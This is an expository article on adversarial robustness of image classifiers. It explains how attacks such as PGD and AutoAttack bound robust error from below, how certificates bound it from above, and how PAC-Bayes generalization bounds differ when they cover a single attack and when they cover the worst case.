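# Worst-case robust error: why a bound against one attack says little, and how AutoAttack estimates it from below

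## Robust error and what an attack can show about it

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, and a change to the picture too small for a person to notice can make them return the wrong label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to the teams of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, working independently. The field that grew out of the discovery is called adversarial robustness.

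Robust error, the central measure in the field, is the share of pictures for which some small permitted change produces a wrong label. Nobody can compute it for most networks, so researchers use attacks to bound it from below and certificates to bound it from above. An attack searches for harmful changes and may miss some, so the share of pictures on which it succeeds is at most the robust error. A certificate proves that a given picture has no harmful change, so the share of pictures without a certificate is at least the robust error. The usual attack for this purpose is AutoAttack, a set of four searches that Croce and Hein (2020) put together in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

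### Scores, margins and permitted changes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the list has 3,072 entries. The classifier is a neural network that turns this list $x$ into one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

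The margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for everything else. Its margin is 0.5. If a small change moves those two scores to 3.7 and 3.9, the margin falls to −0.2 and the answer becomes "dog". A negative margin always means a wrong answer. (Exact ties are rare enough to ignore.)

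Which changes count as small? The threat model fixes this. It is the set of changed pictures that an attacker may use, usually every valid picture within distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $p$ sets how distance is measured. The two most common choices are the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single entry, and the $\ell_2$ distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of robust models, uses $\epsilon = 8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $0.5$ for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10. Image files store colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every colour value change at the same time, each by up to eight steps.

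Neither set contains the other. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Shifting one value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but far exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ one. A robust error is therefore meaningful only with a stated threat model. Researchers pick these budgets so that the true label should not change anywhere in the set. Croce and colleagues treat robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient. Rotations and colour shifts, for instance, mostly fall outside both sets.

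An adversarial example is a picture $x'$ in $B_\epsilon(x)$ with a negative margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why such pictures are so common. If a score is a weighted sum of the entries, an attacker can raise each entry by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lower it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. Each change raises the score, so the total increase is $\epsilon$ times the number of entries times the average size of a weight. With 3,072 entries and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by about 96 times the average size of a weight, although each entry moves by only about 3% of its range.

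### Robust error as a maximum

Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The robust error of a classifier is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}[m(x', y) < 0]\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over pictures and their correct labels, in practice over a test set that the network did not see in training. For each picture, the maximum is 1 if at least one adversarial example exists and 0 otherwise. The unchanged picture belongs to its own ball, so a picture that the network already gets wrong also counts as an error. Robust accuracy is $1 - R$.

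An attack $A$ is an algorithm that receives the network, the picture and the label, and returns one picture $A(x,y)$ from the ball. Putting its output where the maximizer stood gives the attack error:

$$E_A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}[m(A(x,y), y) < 0]\Big]$$

By convention, a picture that the model misclassifies before any change also counts toward $E_A$, whatever the attack returns. The difference $R - E_A$ is the search gap, the share of pictures that are vulnerable but that the attack missed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the same two quantities with a general loss in place of right and wrong, and calls the difference between them obscurity.

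Uesato and colleagues warn against treating attack error like ordinary test error. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of error on new pictures. It may be too high or too low by chance, but more test pictures shrink the discrepancy. Attack error has the same kind of sampling noise, but it is also always biased downwards. Only a better search reduces that bias, so testing on a million pictures instead of ten thousand would leave it unchanged.

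### Two basic attacks

The error indicator stays at 0 until the network's answer becomes wrong, so it can't guide a search. Attacks therefore try to increase a smoother quantity, a loss $L$ that grows as the answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each entry of the picture, the rate at which the loss changes as that entry increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient efficiently.

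The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

It comes from treating the loss as a straight-line function near $x$. Under that approximation each entry contributes its own change times its own gradient, and the best change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget is the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. (For an $\ell_2$ budget, the corresponding step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$.)

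For some models, such as logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change in the box despite the approximation. Logistic regression passes one weighted sum through a fixed increasing curve. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with $\epsilon = 0.25$ the method raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network bends, and a gradient measured at $x$ can point the wrong way by the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes shorter steps and measures the gradient again after each one:

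$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, projection clips each colour value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. If a value started at 100 out of 255 and the steps have moved it to 110, an $\epsilon$ of 8 on the same scale brings it back to 108. The search can start from the original picture or from a random point in the ball. If time allows, the attacker can run it again from other random points and keep the best result.

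Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran both methods on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD's adversarial examples. The network's error was 12.7% on unchanged pictures, 43.9% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 54.2% under PGD with twenty steps. The network and its robust error were the same in every test, and only the amount of searching changed. These results don't rule out a robust error above 54.2%.

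### The order of the bounds

If attack $A$ finds an adversarial example for a picture, the picture counts towards both $E_A$ and the robust error $R$. A picture can also count towards $R$ alone, because the attack may miss an adversarial example that is in the ball. Averaging over pictures gives $E_A \le R$.

If we also run attack B and count a picture as an error when either attack succeeds, we have an ensemble attack. It succeeds on every picture where A did, and perhaps on more, so its error is at least $E_A$. Each success is a real adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network on it, so the ensemble's error cannot exceed $R$. Adding an attack, even a weak one, therefore never loosens the lower bound on $R$.

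Certificates close the order from above. If a proof is sound, the picture it covers has no adversarial example, so every vulnerable picture must be among those without a certificate. The certified error $C$ is the share of pictures that lack one. In full:

$$E_A \;\le\; E_{A \cup B} \;\le\; R \;\le\; C$$

Brau and colleagues use "certificate" differently, to mean a proof that the network's answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. They warn that a confidently wrong network can also be stable. They then count only the correctly classified pictures, so they get the same $C$.

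Ten pictures, all classified correctly before any change, are enough to see every term:

| Quantity | Pictures counted as errors | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 70% |
| Attack B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40% | 60% |
| A and B as an ensemble | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Robust error | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | 40% |
| Certified error | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% | 30% |

Attack A is weaker than B, but it finds an adversarial example for picture 1, which B missed. Picture 6 is vulnerable, but neither attack found an adversarial example for it. Picture 7 is safe, but no one has proved it, and only pictures 8, 9 and 10 have certificates. Someone who knew only the results of both attacks and the certificates could say that robust error lies between 50% and 70%. They couldn't tell pictures 6 and 7 apart, because neither has a known adversarial example or a proof that none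 exists.

Papers and leaderboards mostly report accuracy rather than error, so an attack's lower bound on robust error appears as an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a paper reports 50% robust accuracy from attacks alone, the true robust accuracy is 50% or less. In the April 2026 version of the RobustBench leaderboard, for example, a model near the top scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below another model's 73.71%.

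In rare cases, all the terms are known for a real network. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) studied a small classifier of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in $\ell_\infty$. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. The robust error was 4.38%. PGD had given an attack error of 4.11%, so it had missed 27 vulnerable pictures. An earlier certification method had given a certified error of 5.82%, so it had failed to certify 144 safe ones.

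### Why the middle term is hard to compute

The ball contains too many pictures to try them all. With whole-number colour values and a budget of eight steps either way, each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted pictures. Even the box's corners, where every entry has moved by the full $\epsilon$, number about $10^{925}$.

The worst case is hard to find because the box around a picture is large and a network's loss has many separate local maxima inside it. A search that climbs to one maximum gives no information about the others. For logistic regression the box is just as large, but one gradient finds the worst corner. The network's maximization problem is non-concave (or non-convex, when written as a minimization of the margin). Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures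 per dataset. The maxima it found lay far apart, but their loss values were nearly equal, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD reaches about as high a loss as any gradient-based method will. That is a reasonable reading, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist, and 100,000 starts are few compared with $10^{925}$ corners.

The difficulty also has a formal side. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input meeting given linear conditions is NP-complete. This puts it among a large family of problems for which no one knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof builds a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause lists three statements, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes at least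 one statement in every clause true. If the inputs $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not, and the $\max$ is a ReLU. Adding up the clauses gives a network whose output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A general method for finding the right input would therefore solve every such puzzle. The appendix of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the hardness to the problem an attack faces, maximizing a loss over a box. Settling for a rough answer may not help: Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the smallest harmful change within a guaranteed factor is hard when distance is the sum of the changes to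 all entries, unless P = NP.

The problem can be hard even without thousands of input dimensions. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it stays NP-complete for a network with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four ReLUs per layer, provided the network may have many layers. Their construction folds the interval repeatedly until the inputs that matter lie in tiny neighbourhoods of $2^n$ separate points, one for each way of assigning true and false to $n$ variables.

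These are all worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. They do not rule out an exact answer for a particular trained network, and Tjeng and colleagues computed one for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. When Croce and colleagues designed the RobustBench leaderboard, exact methods did not yet scale to its much larger networks. Croce and colleagues also left out certificates because they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin. The leaderboard for norm-bounded changes reports only attack results.

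## What a generalization bound against one attack proves

An attack error is measured on the pictures that somebody attacked, but people who rely on a classifier will mostly show it other pictures. Learning theory addresses this gap with generalization bounds, which are theorems that limit how far a classifier's error on new pictures can exceed its error on the training pictures. Since 2018, theorists have proved such bounds for neural networks under attack. Some limit the error under one named attack, and others limit robust error. The two kinds look almost identical when written out, so a bound on attack error is easy to mistake for a bound on robust error.

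### From training pictures to new ones

Training adjusts a network's weights until it does well on the training pictures, so its error on those pictures understates its error on new ones. The gap is large under attack. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD's adversarial examples, with accuracy of about 96% on attacked training pictures and 47% on attacked test pictures.

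For a network chosen before the pictures were collected, elementary statistics is enough to bound the true error. With 10,000 pictures, the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than 1.3 percentage points is below 5%. This argument doesn't work on the training pictures, because the network's weights depend on them. A generalization bound therefore has to hold simultaneously for every network that training might have produced, and it includes a penalty for the richness of that family.

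One measure of richness is Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of the $n$ training pictures to get signs $s_i = \pm 1$, find the network in the family $\mathcal{F}$ whose losses line up best with the signs, and average over all tosses:

$$\mathfrak{R} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, L(f(x_i), y_i)\Big]$$

A family that can match random signs can also fit a training sample by luck. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ every network in the family satisfies

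$$\text{average loss on new pictures} \;\le\; \text{average loss on training pictures} + 2\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

Yin and colleagues replaced $L$ with the worst loss in the ball. This loss is also between 0 and 1, so the inequality still holds. The difficulty is now in $\mathfrak{R}$, which involves a maximum over the ball for every picture. For two-class linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ changes, they proved that this complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one. It also grows with the number of entries in the picture, unless the sum of the absolute weights is limited. Deep networks are much harder to analyze this way.

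### The PAC-Bayes margin method

The other common route measures how much random noise a network's weights can tolerate. It compares two distributions over weights. The first is the prior $P$, which must not depend on the training pictures; here it is a bell curve around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The second is the trained weights $w$ plus random noise $u$ of the same variance. David McAllester's 1999 PAC-Bayes theorem says that the average error of these noisy networks on new pictures exceeds their average error on the training pictures by at most a penalty, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. Here the divergence is $\|w\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so a network that tolerates a lot of noise gets a small penalty because $\sigma$ can be large.

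That is a result about noisy copies, and people want one about $w$ itself. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro supplied the link in 2017 by using the margin. Let $\hat e_\gamma$ be the share of training pictures with a margin of at most $\gamma$, and $e_0$ the share of new pictures with a margin of at most 0, which is the ordinary error. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$e_0 \;\le\; \hat e_\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) + \ln(6n/\eta)}{n-1}}$$

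provided that, at least half the time, the noise moves every score on every possible picture by less than $\gamma/4$. The reason is short. If two scores each move by less than $\gamma/4$, the margin moves by less than $\gamma/2$. A new picture that $w$ gets wrong therefore has a margin below $\gamma/2$ under the noisy weights. In the same way, a training picture with a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ under the noisy weights has one below $\gamma$ under $w$. McAllester's theorem connects the two noisy quantities.

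Noise in one layer passes through all the later layers, and each can stretch it by up to its spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$, the largest factor by which its weight matrix $W_i$ can lengthen a vector. The tolerable noise is therefore roughly $\gamma$ divided by the product of the spectral norms, and the penalty grows with that product divided by $\gamma\sqrt{n}$. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) states that a tight bound needs low spectral complexity and a high margin.

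### Three theorems for three attacks

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) extends the method to attacked pictures. It proves one theorem for each of three attacks, all using straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step of length $\epsilon$ along the loss gradient. The projected gradient method (PGM) is PGD with $r$ steps of length at most $\alpha$. Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM) has no fixed ball and instead chooses the change $\delta$ to maximize the loss minus a distance penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. If $\lambda$ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, this objective has a single maximum, and gradient ascent finds it.

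Write $E^\gamma_{\text{fgm}}$ for the share of new pictures whose margin is at most $\gamma$ after the FGM step, and put a hat on it for the same share among the training pictures. The FGM theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$E^0_{\text{fgm}} \;\le\; \hat E^\gamma_{\text{fgm}} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(b+\epsilon)^2 D^2 h \log(Dh)\,\Phi_{\text{fgm}} + D\log\frac{Dn\log M}{\eta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right)$$

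$$\Phi_{\text{fgm}} = S^2\, V\, \Big(1+\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\,S\,T\Big)^2$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $O(\cdot)$ | "at most a constant times" |
| $n$ | number of training pictures |
| $D$ and $h$ | number of layers, and number of units per layer |
| $\rho_i$ | spectral norm of layer $i$ |
| $S$ | product of all the spectral norms, $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_D$ |
| $T$ | sum of the running products, $\rho_1 + \rho_1\rho_2 + \dots + \rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_D$ |
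| $V$ | for each layer, the sum of its squared weights divided by $\rho_i^2$, added up over all layers |
| $b$ | greatest straight-line length of any picture, read as a list of numbers |
| $\epsilon$ | the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget |
| $\gamma$ | margin required on the training pictures |
| $M$ | limit on how far one layer's spectral norm may lie, as a ratio, from the geometric mean over all layers |
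| $\eta$ | chance of drawing a training sample for which the bound fails |
| $\kappa$ | smallest length that the loss gradient may have |

The theorem also requires the loss and the activation function to be smooth. Tanh and ELU qualify, but ReLU does not.

The new quantity in the bound is $\kappa$, a minimum length for the gradient. The proof has to show that a small change in the weights leads to a small change in the attacked picture. FGM uses only the direction of the gradient, which a small error can change a lot when the gradient is short. An error of 0.01 hardly turns a gradient of length 1, but it can reverse one of length 0.005 and move the attacked picture to the opposite side of the ball. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient has length at least $\kappa$ at every point within $\epsilon$ of any possible picture, for every label and every network in the family.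 As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity.

They checked the assumption by plotting gradient lengths at the training pictures for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and judged that it seemed to hold once they had limited the network's spectral norms. This is weak evidence, because the assumption must hold at all points near all pictures. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident of the correct answer, so the assumption is most doubtful for pictures that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

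The PGM bound has a further problem. In place of the single factor $\epsilon/\kappa$ it contains

$$\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-q^r}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}\,\Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is an upper limit, computed from the spectral norms, on how fast the loss gradient can change. If $q$ is below 1, the fraction never exceeds $1/(1-q)$. If $q$ is 2 and the attack takes 15 steps, the number that Farnia and colleagues used in their experiments, the fraction is 32,767. So the bound can get much weaker as the attack searches for longer. The WRM theorem avoids $\kappa$ in this factor but needs $\lambda$ to exceed $\Lambda$, and its penalty grows without limit as the two approach each other.

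If all the assumptions hold and the penalty is small, the theorem puts an upper limit on $E^0_{\text{fgm}}$, the error under FGM on new pictures. Robust error is at least as large as $E^0_{\text{fgm}}$ and may be above or below that limit. Yin and colleagues made a similar objection the same year, calling a setting where the learner has the attacker's algorithm "a weaker notion" than their own.

Farnia and colleagues used the theorems to design a training method that keeps the spectral norms small. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy on test pictures attacked with FGM from 54% to 63%, while accuracy on attacked training pictures fell from 98% to 93%. Test accuracy rose by 11 points under PGM and 4 under WRM. Each network was tested against the same attack used to train it.

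### A loss that defeats all three attacks

A small example shows how little a limit on attack error can mean. Take a picture with only two entries, place it at the origin, and let the attacker move it anywhere in a disc of radius 1. In this example $x$ and $y$ are the two coordinates (not a picture and its label), the loss is

$$L(x, y) = x + 2y^2,$$

and the network answers wrongly wherever the loss exceeds 1.5.

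The gradient is $(1, 4y)$. Its length, $\sqrt{1+16y^2}$, is at least 1 everywhere, so the assumption holds with $\kappa = 1$. At the origin the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the FGM step ends at $(1, 0)$, where the loss is 1. PGD from the centre ends at the same point. Its second coordinate starts at zero, which makes the second entry of the gradient zero, so the search stays on the horizontal axis until it reaches $(1, 0)$. There the gradient points directly out of the disc, and each projection brings the search back to the same point. WRM requires $\lambda > 4$ here, and it finds the exact peak of its own problem at $(1/\lambda, 0)$, where the loss is below 0.25. None of the three attacks finds a point that the model gets wrong.

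On the edge of the disc, $y^2 = 1 - x^2$, so the loss there is $x + 2 - 2x^2$. It peaks at 2.125 when $x = 0.25$, well above 1.5. Adversarial examples are also common, since the loss exceeds 1.5 on 40% of the circle.

If every picture behaved like this one, the model's error under each attack would be 0% on training pictures and on new ones. A generalization bound for any one of these attacks could be perfectly tight, and the robust error would still be 100%.

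Dividing the loss by 5 makes both its slope and the rate of change of its gradient less than 1, as the smoothness conditions require. The threshold becomes 0.3 and $\kappa$ becomes 0.2. FGM and PGD end where they did before, and so does WRM if its $\lambda$ is also divided by 5. The function doesn't come from a trained network, but it shows that the assumption about $\kappa$ gives no protection. A minimum gradient length rules out maxima inside the ball, where the gradient would be zero, but an attack can still stop at a poor point on the edge.

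A slightly better attack, PGD from a random starting point, would succeed here. It almost certainly starts off the horizontal axis, where the gradient pushes it further away and up to 2.125. A theorem about PGD from the centre does not apply to PGD from a random start.

### A bound on the worst case

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, made this objection the starting point of a new theorem. They argue that attacks have become much stronger than the three that Farnia and colleagues analysed, so a bound against a single attack "provides a limited robustness guarantee". Their example is AutoAttack, which they say gives a close lower estimate of robust error. That closeness is judged from experience and not proved, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even a generalization bound on AutoAttack's own error would not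 bound robust error, which can be higher.

They bound robust error directly. Let $R^\gamma$ be the share of new pictures for which some permitted change brings the margin to $\gamma$ or below, and $\hat R^\gamma$ the same share among the training pictures. Apart from ties, $R^0$ is the robust error. For ReLU networks, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R^0 \;\le\; \hat R^\gamma + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(b+\epsilon)^2 D^2 h \ln(Dh)\,\Phi + \ln\frac{Dn}{\eta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right), \qquad \Phi = S^2\, V$$

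The quantities $S$ and $V$ depend on the weights as they do in the FGM theorem. The bound has no $\kappa$ and does not depend on any attack. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ recovers the 2017 bound for unattacked pictures. A variant covers any set of permitted changes by replacing $b + \epsilon$ with the greatest length of a changed picture.

The proof rests on a lemma about minima. Let $g_w(x')$ be the score of one class minus the score of another on the changed picture $x'$, for a network with weights $w$. Suppose that replacing $w$ with nearby weights $w'$ changes $g$ by at most $c$ at every point of the ball. Then the minimum of $g$ over the ball also changes by at most $c$. To see this, let $x_1$ be the point where $g_w$ is smallest and $x_2$ the point where $g_{w'}$ is smallest. Then

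$$g_w(x_1) \;\le\; g_w(x_2) \;\le\; g_{w'}(x_2) + c$$

The first step holds because $x_1$ is the minimizer for $w$, and the second because no point changes by more than $c$. So the minimum for $w$ is at most $c$ above the minimum for $w'$. Exchanging the roles of $w$ and $w'$ gives the opposite inequality, which completes the proof.

The lemma compares only the minimum values, so the two minimizers may be far apart. This is why it works for the true minimum but can fail for an algorithm's output. In the disc example, suppose a tiny change in the weights adds $0.001y$ to the loss. No point's loss changes by more than 0.001, so the true maximum doesn't either. But PGD from the centre now starts with a slight push off the axis, which grows at every step. After a few dozen steps of length 0.1, the loss passes 1.5 on its way to about 2.126, whereas before the change the same search ended at 1.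 The factor $q^r$ in the PGM theorem allows for this kind of growth. Farnia and colleagues needed $\kappa$ for the same reason, because their proof has to follow the attack's output as the weights change.

The rest of the proof follows the 2017 argument, but replaces the ordinary margin with the worst margin in the ball. Every point in the ball has length at most $b + \epsilon$, so the calculation of tolerable noise still holds with $b$ replaced by $b + \epsilon$.

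The penalty in Xiao and colleagues' bound is smaller than the one in the FGM bound because it lacks the factor containing $\kappa$. But the first term, $\hat R^\gamma$, is at least as large as its FGM counterpart, $\hat E^\gamma_{\text{fgm}}$, so the right-hand side as a whole need not be smaller, although they call their bound tighter. They also restate the FGM theorem for ReLU networks, which the original excludes.

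### The term that nobody can compute

To get a number from the worst-case theorem, we need $\hat R^\gamma$, which depends on a worst case over the ball around each training picture. Computing this kind of maximum is infeasible for most networks, so the theorem moves the problem from test pictures to training pictures without solving it.

Replacing $\hat R^\gamma$ in the bound with $\hat E_A^\gamma$, the error a strong attack finds on the training pictures, can make the inequality false, because $\hat E_A^\gamma$ may be smaller than $\hat R^\gamma$ and is never larger. Suppose the penalty were only 5 points, the true $\hat R^\gamma$ were 30% and the attack found 10%, a search gap of 20 points. The theorem limits robust error to 35%. Using the attack's figure would give a limit of 15%, although the robust error could well be 32%.

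A sound verifier, a program that issues certificates, errs toward overcounting. The training pictures for which it fails to prove that the margin stays above $\gamma$ throughout the ball include every picture counted in $\hat R^\gamma$ and perhaps some others, so using their count instead leaves the inequality true. The verifier has to prove a margin of more than $\gamma$, which is harder than proving that the answer is correct. In their theorem for networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues similarly replaced the worst-case loss with an upper limit that comes from semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that standard software can perform.

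But anyone who has a verifier can also run it on test pictures. Because the network is fixed before the test, the elementary statistics from the beginning of this section apply, and with 10,000 pictures the allowance for bad luck is about 1.3 points. A generalization bound is useful in practice only if its penalty is comparably small, or if no pictures can be set aside for testing.

### How large the penalty is

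Xiao and colleagues computed the penalty for VGG-19 networks, a standard 19-layer design, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The gap is the measured difference between test error and training error.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without attack | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| 2017 bound on that gap | $1.33 \times 10^4$ | $1.34 \times 10^9$ | $3.41 \times 10^{11}$ |
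| Gap under attack | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Worst-case bound | $3.23 \times 10^4$ | $5.97 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.66 \times 10^{13}$ |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of $5.97 \times 10^{10}$ excludes nothing, and theorists call it vacuous. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, so with the same weights, CIFAR-10 would need about $10^{26}$ images instead of its 50,000 to bring the bound below 1. The bound is this large mostly because it multiplies the layers' spectral norms, which assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum at the same time. If each of 19 layers can stretch a vector threefold, the product is over a billion. Xiao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and note that it also affects norm-based bounds that involve no attacker.

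Earlier worst-case bounds contained factors that the ordinary bounds lacked, which suggested that those factors might explain why networks generalize so much worse under attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the factors to the method of proof, since their own bound does without them. They suggest instead that training on adversarial examples produces weights with a larger $\Phi$. Their argument about the factors is convincing, but the table gives mixed support for their alternative explanation. Both bounds rise from MNIST to CIFAR-100, as both gaps do. However, on MNIST the gap under attack is 8.6 times the ordinary gap, while the bound under attack is only 2.4 times the ordinary bound. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 3.3 times as large under attack and the bound is 49 times as large.

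### Bounds below 100%

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) gave the first adversarial bounds for neural networks that exclude some error rates. It changes the classifier in two ways. First, the weights are drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that training produces. Second, for each draw, the classifier labels many copies of the picture, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer, a technique called randomized smoothing. If one answer is frequent enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration of the picture within a given $\ell_2$ budget can change it.

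That guarantee solves the problem of the training term. Mustafa and colleagues count a training picture as an error if the answer is wrong or if its frequency is too low for the guarantee. Call the resulting share $\hat C_Q$. It is never below the worst-case training error, and sampling the noise gives a reliable upper limit on it. With $P$ as the prior, their main theorem is

$$R_Q \;\le\; \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat C_Q,\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\eta)}{n}\right)$$

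where $R_Q$ is the robust error averaged over the random weights. The function $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q, c)$ gives the largest true error rate that is compatible with an observed rate $q$, when $c$ is the permitted divergence between the two. For instance, if $\hat C_Q$ is 40% and the second argument is 0.01, robust error is at most about 47%. The product of spectral norms has gone. In its place is the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior, measured against the amount of noise in the weights.

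The bound stayed below 1 for both a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10, and it lay only slightly above the certified error on held-out images. Training and certifying the larger network took about 30 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The prior also had to be learned from data, because the CIFAR-10 classifier did no better than guessing with a prior chosen without data.

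These results concern smoothed classifiers with random weights, so they do not apply to ordinary networks such as those on the RobustBench leaderboard. However, Mustafa and colleagues also ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks trained without smoothing, and found that the attack error was consistently higher than the certified error of the smoothed networks. The attack error is a lower bound on the robust error of the ordinary networks, and the certified error is an upper bound on that of the smoothed ones, so a better attack could only widen the difference.

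### Later uses of the worst-case theorem

Several groups have since built on the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, mostly as a guide to training. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adapts its proof to the class on which a network is least robust, because a good average can hide one very vulnerable class. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, drop the assumption that the noise in different weights is independent. Their penalty depends on the correlations between weights, and they add a term to the training objective to keep these correlations small. In their experiments, this improved robustness both alone and combined with other training methods. Such results do not depend on the bound being below 1, because the theorem is used to choose what to reduce and experiments test whether reducing it helps.

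*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules or social networks. It also shrinks the penalty by replacing a factor that grows with the width of the hidden layers with one that grows with the number of classes. The right-hand side of the bound still includes the worst-case margin loss on the training sample.

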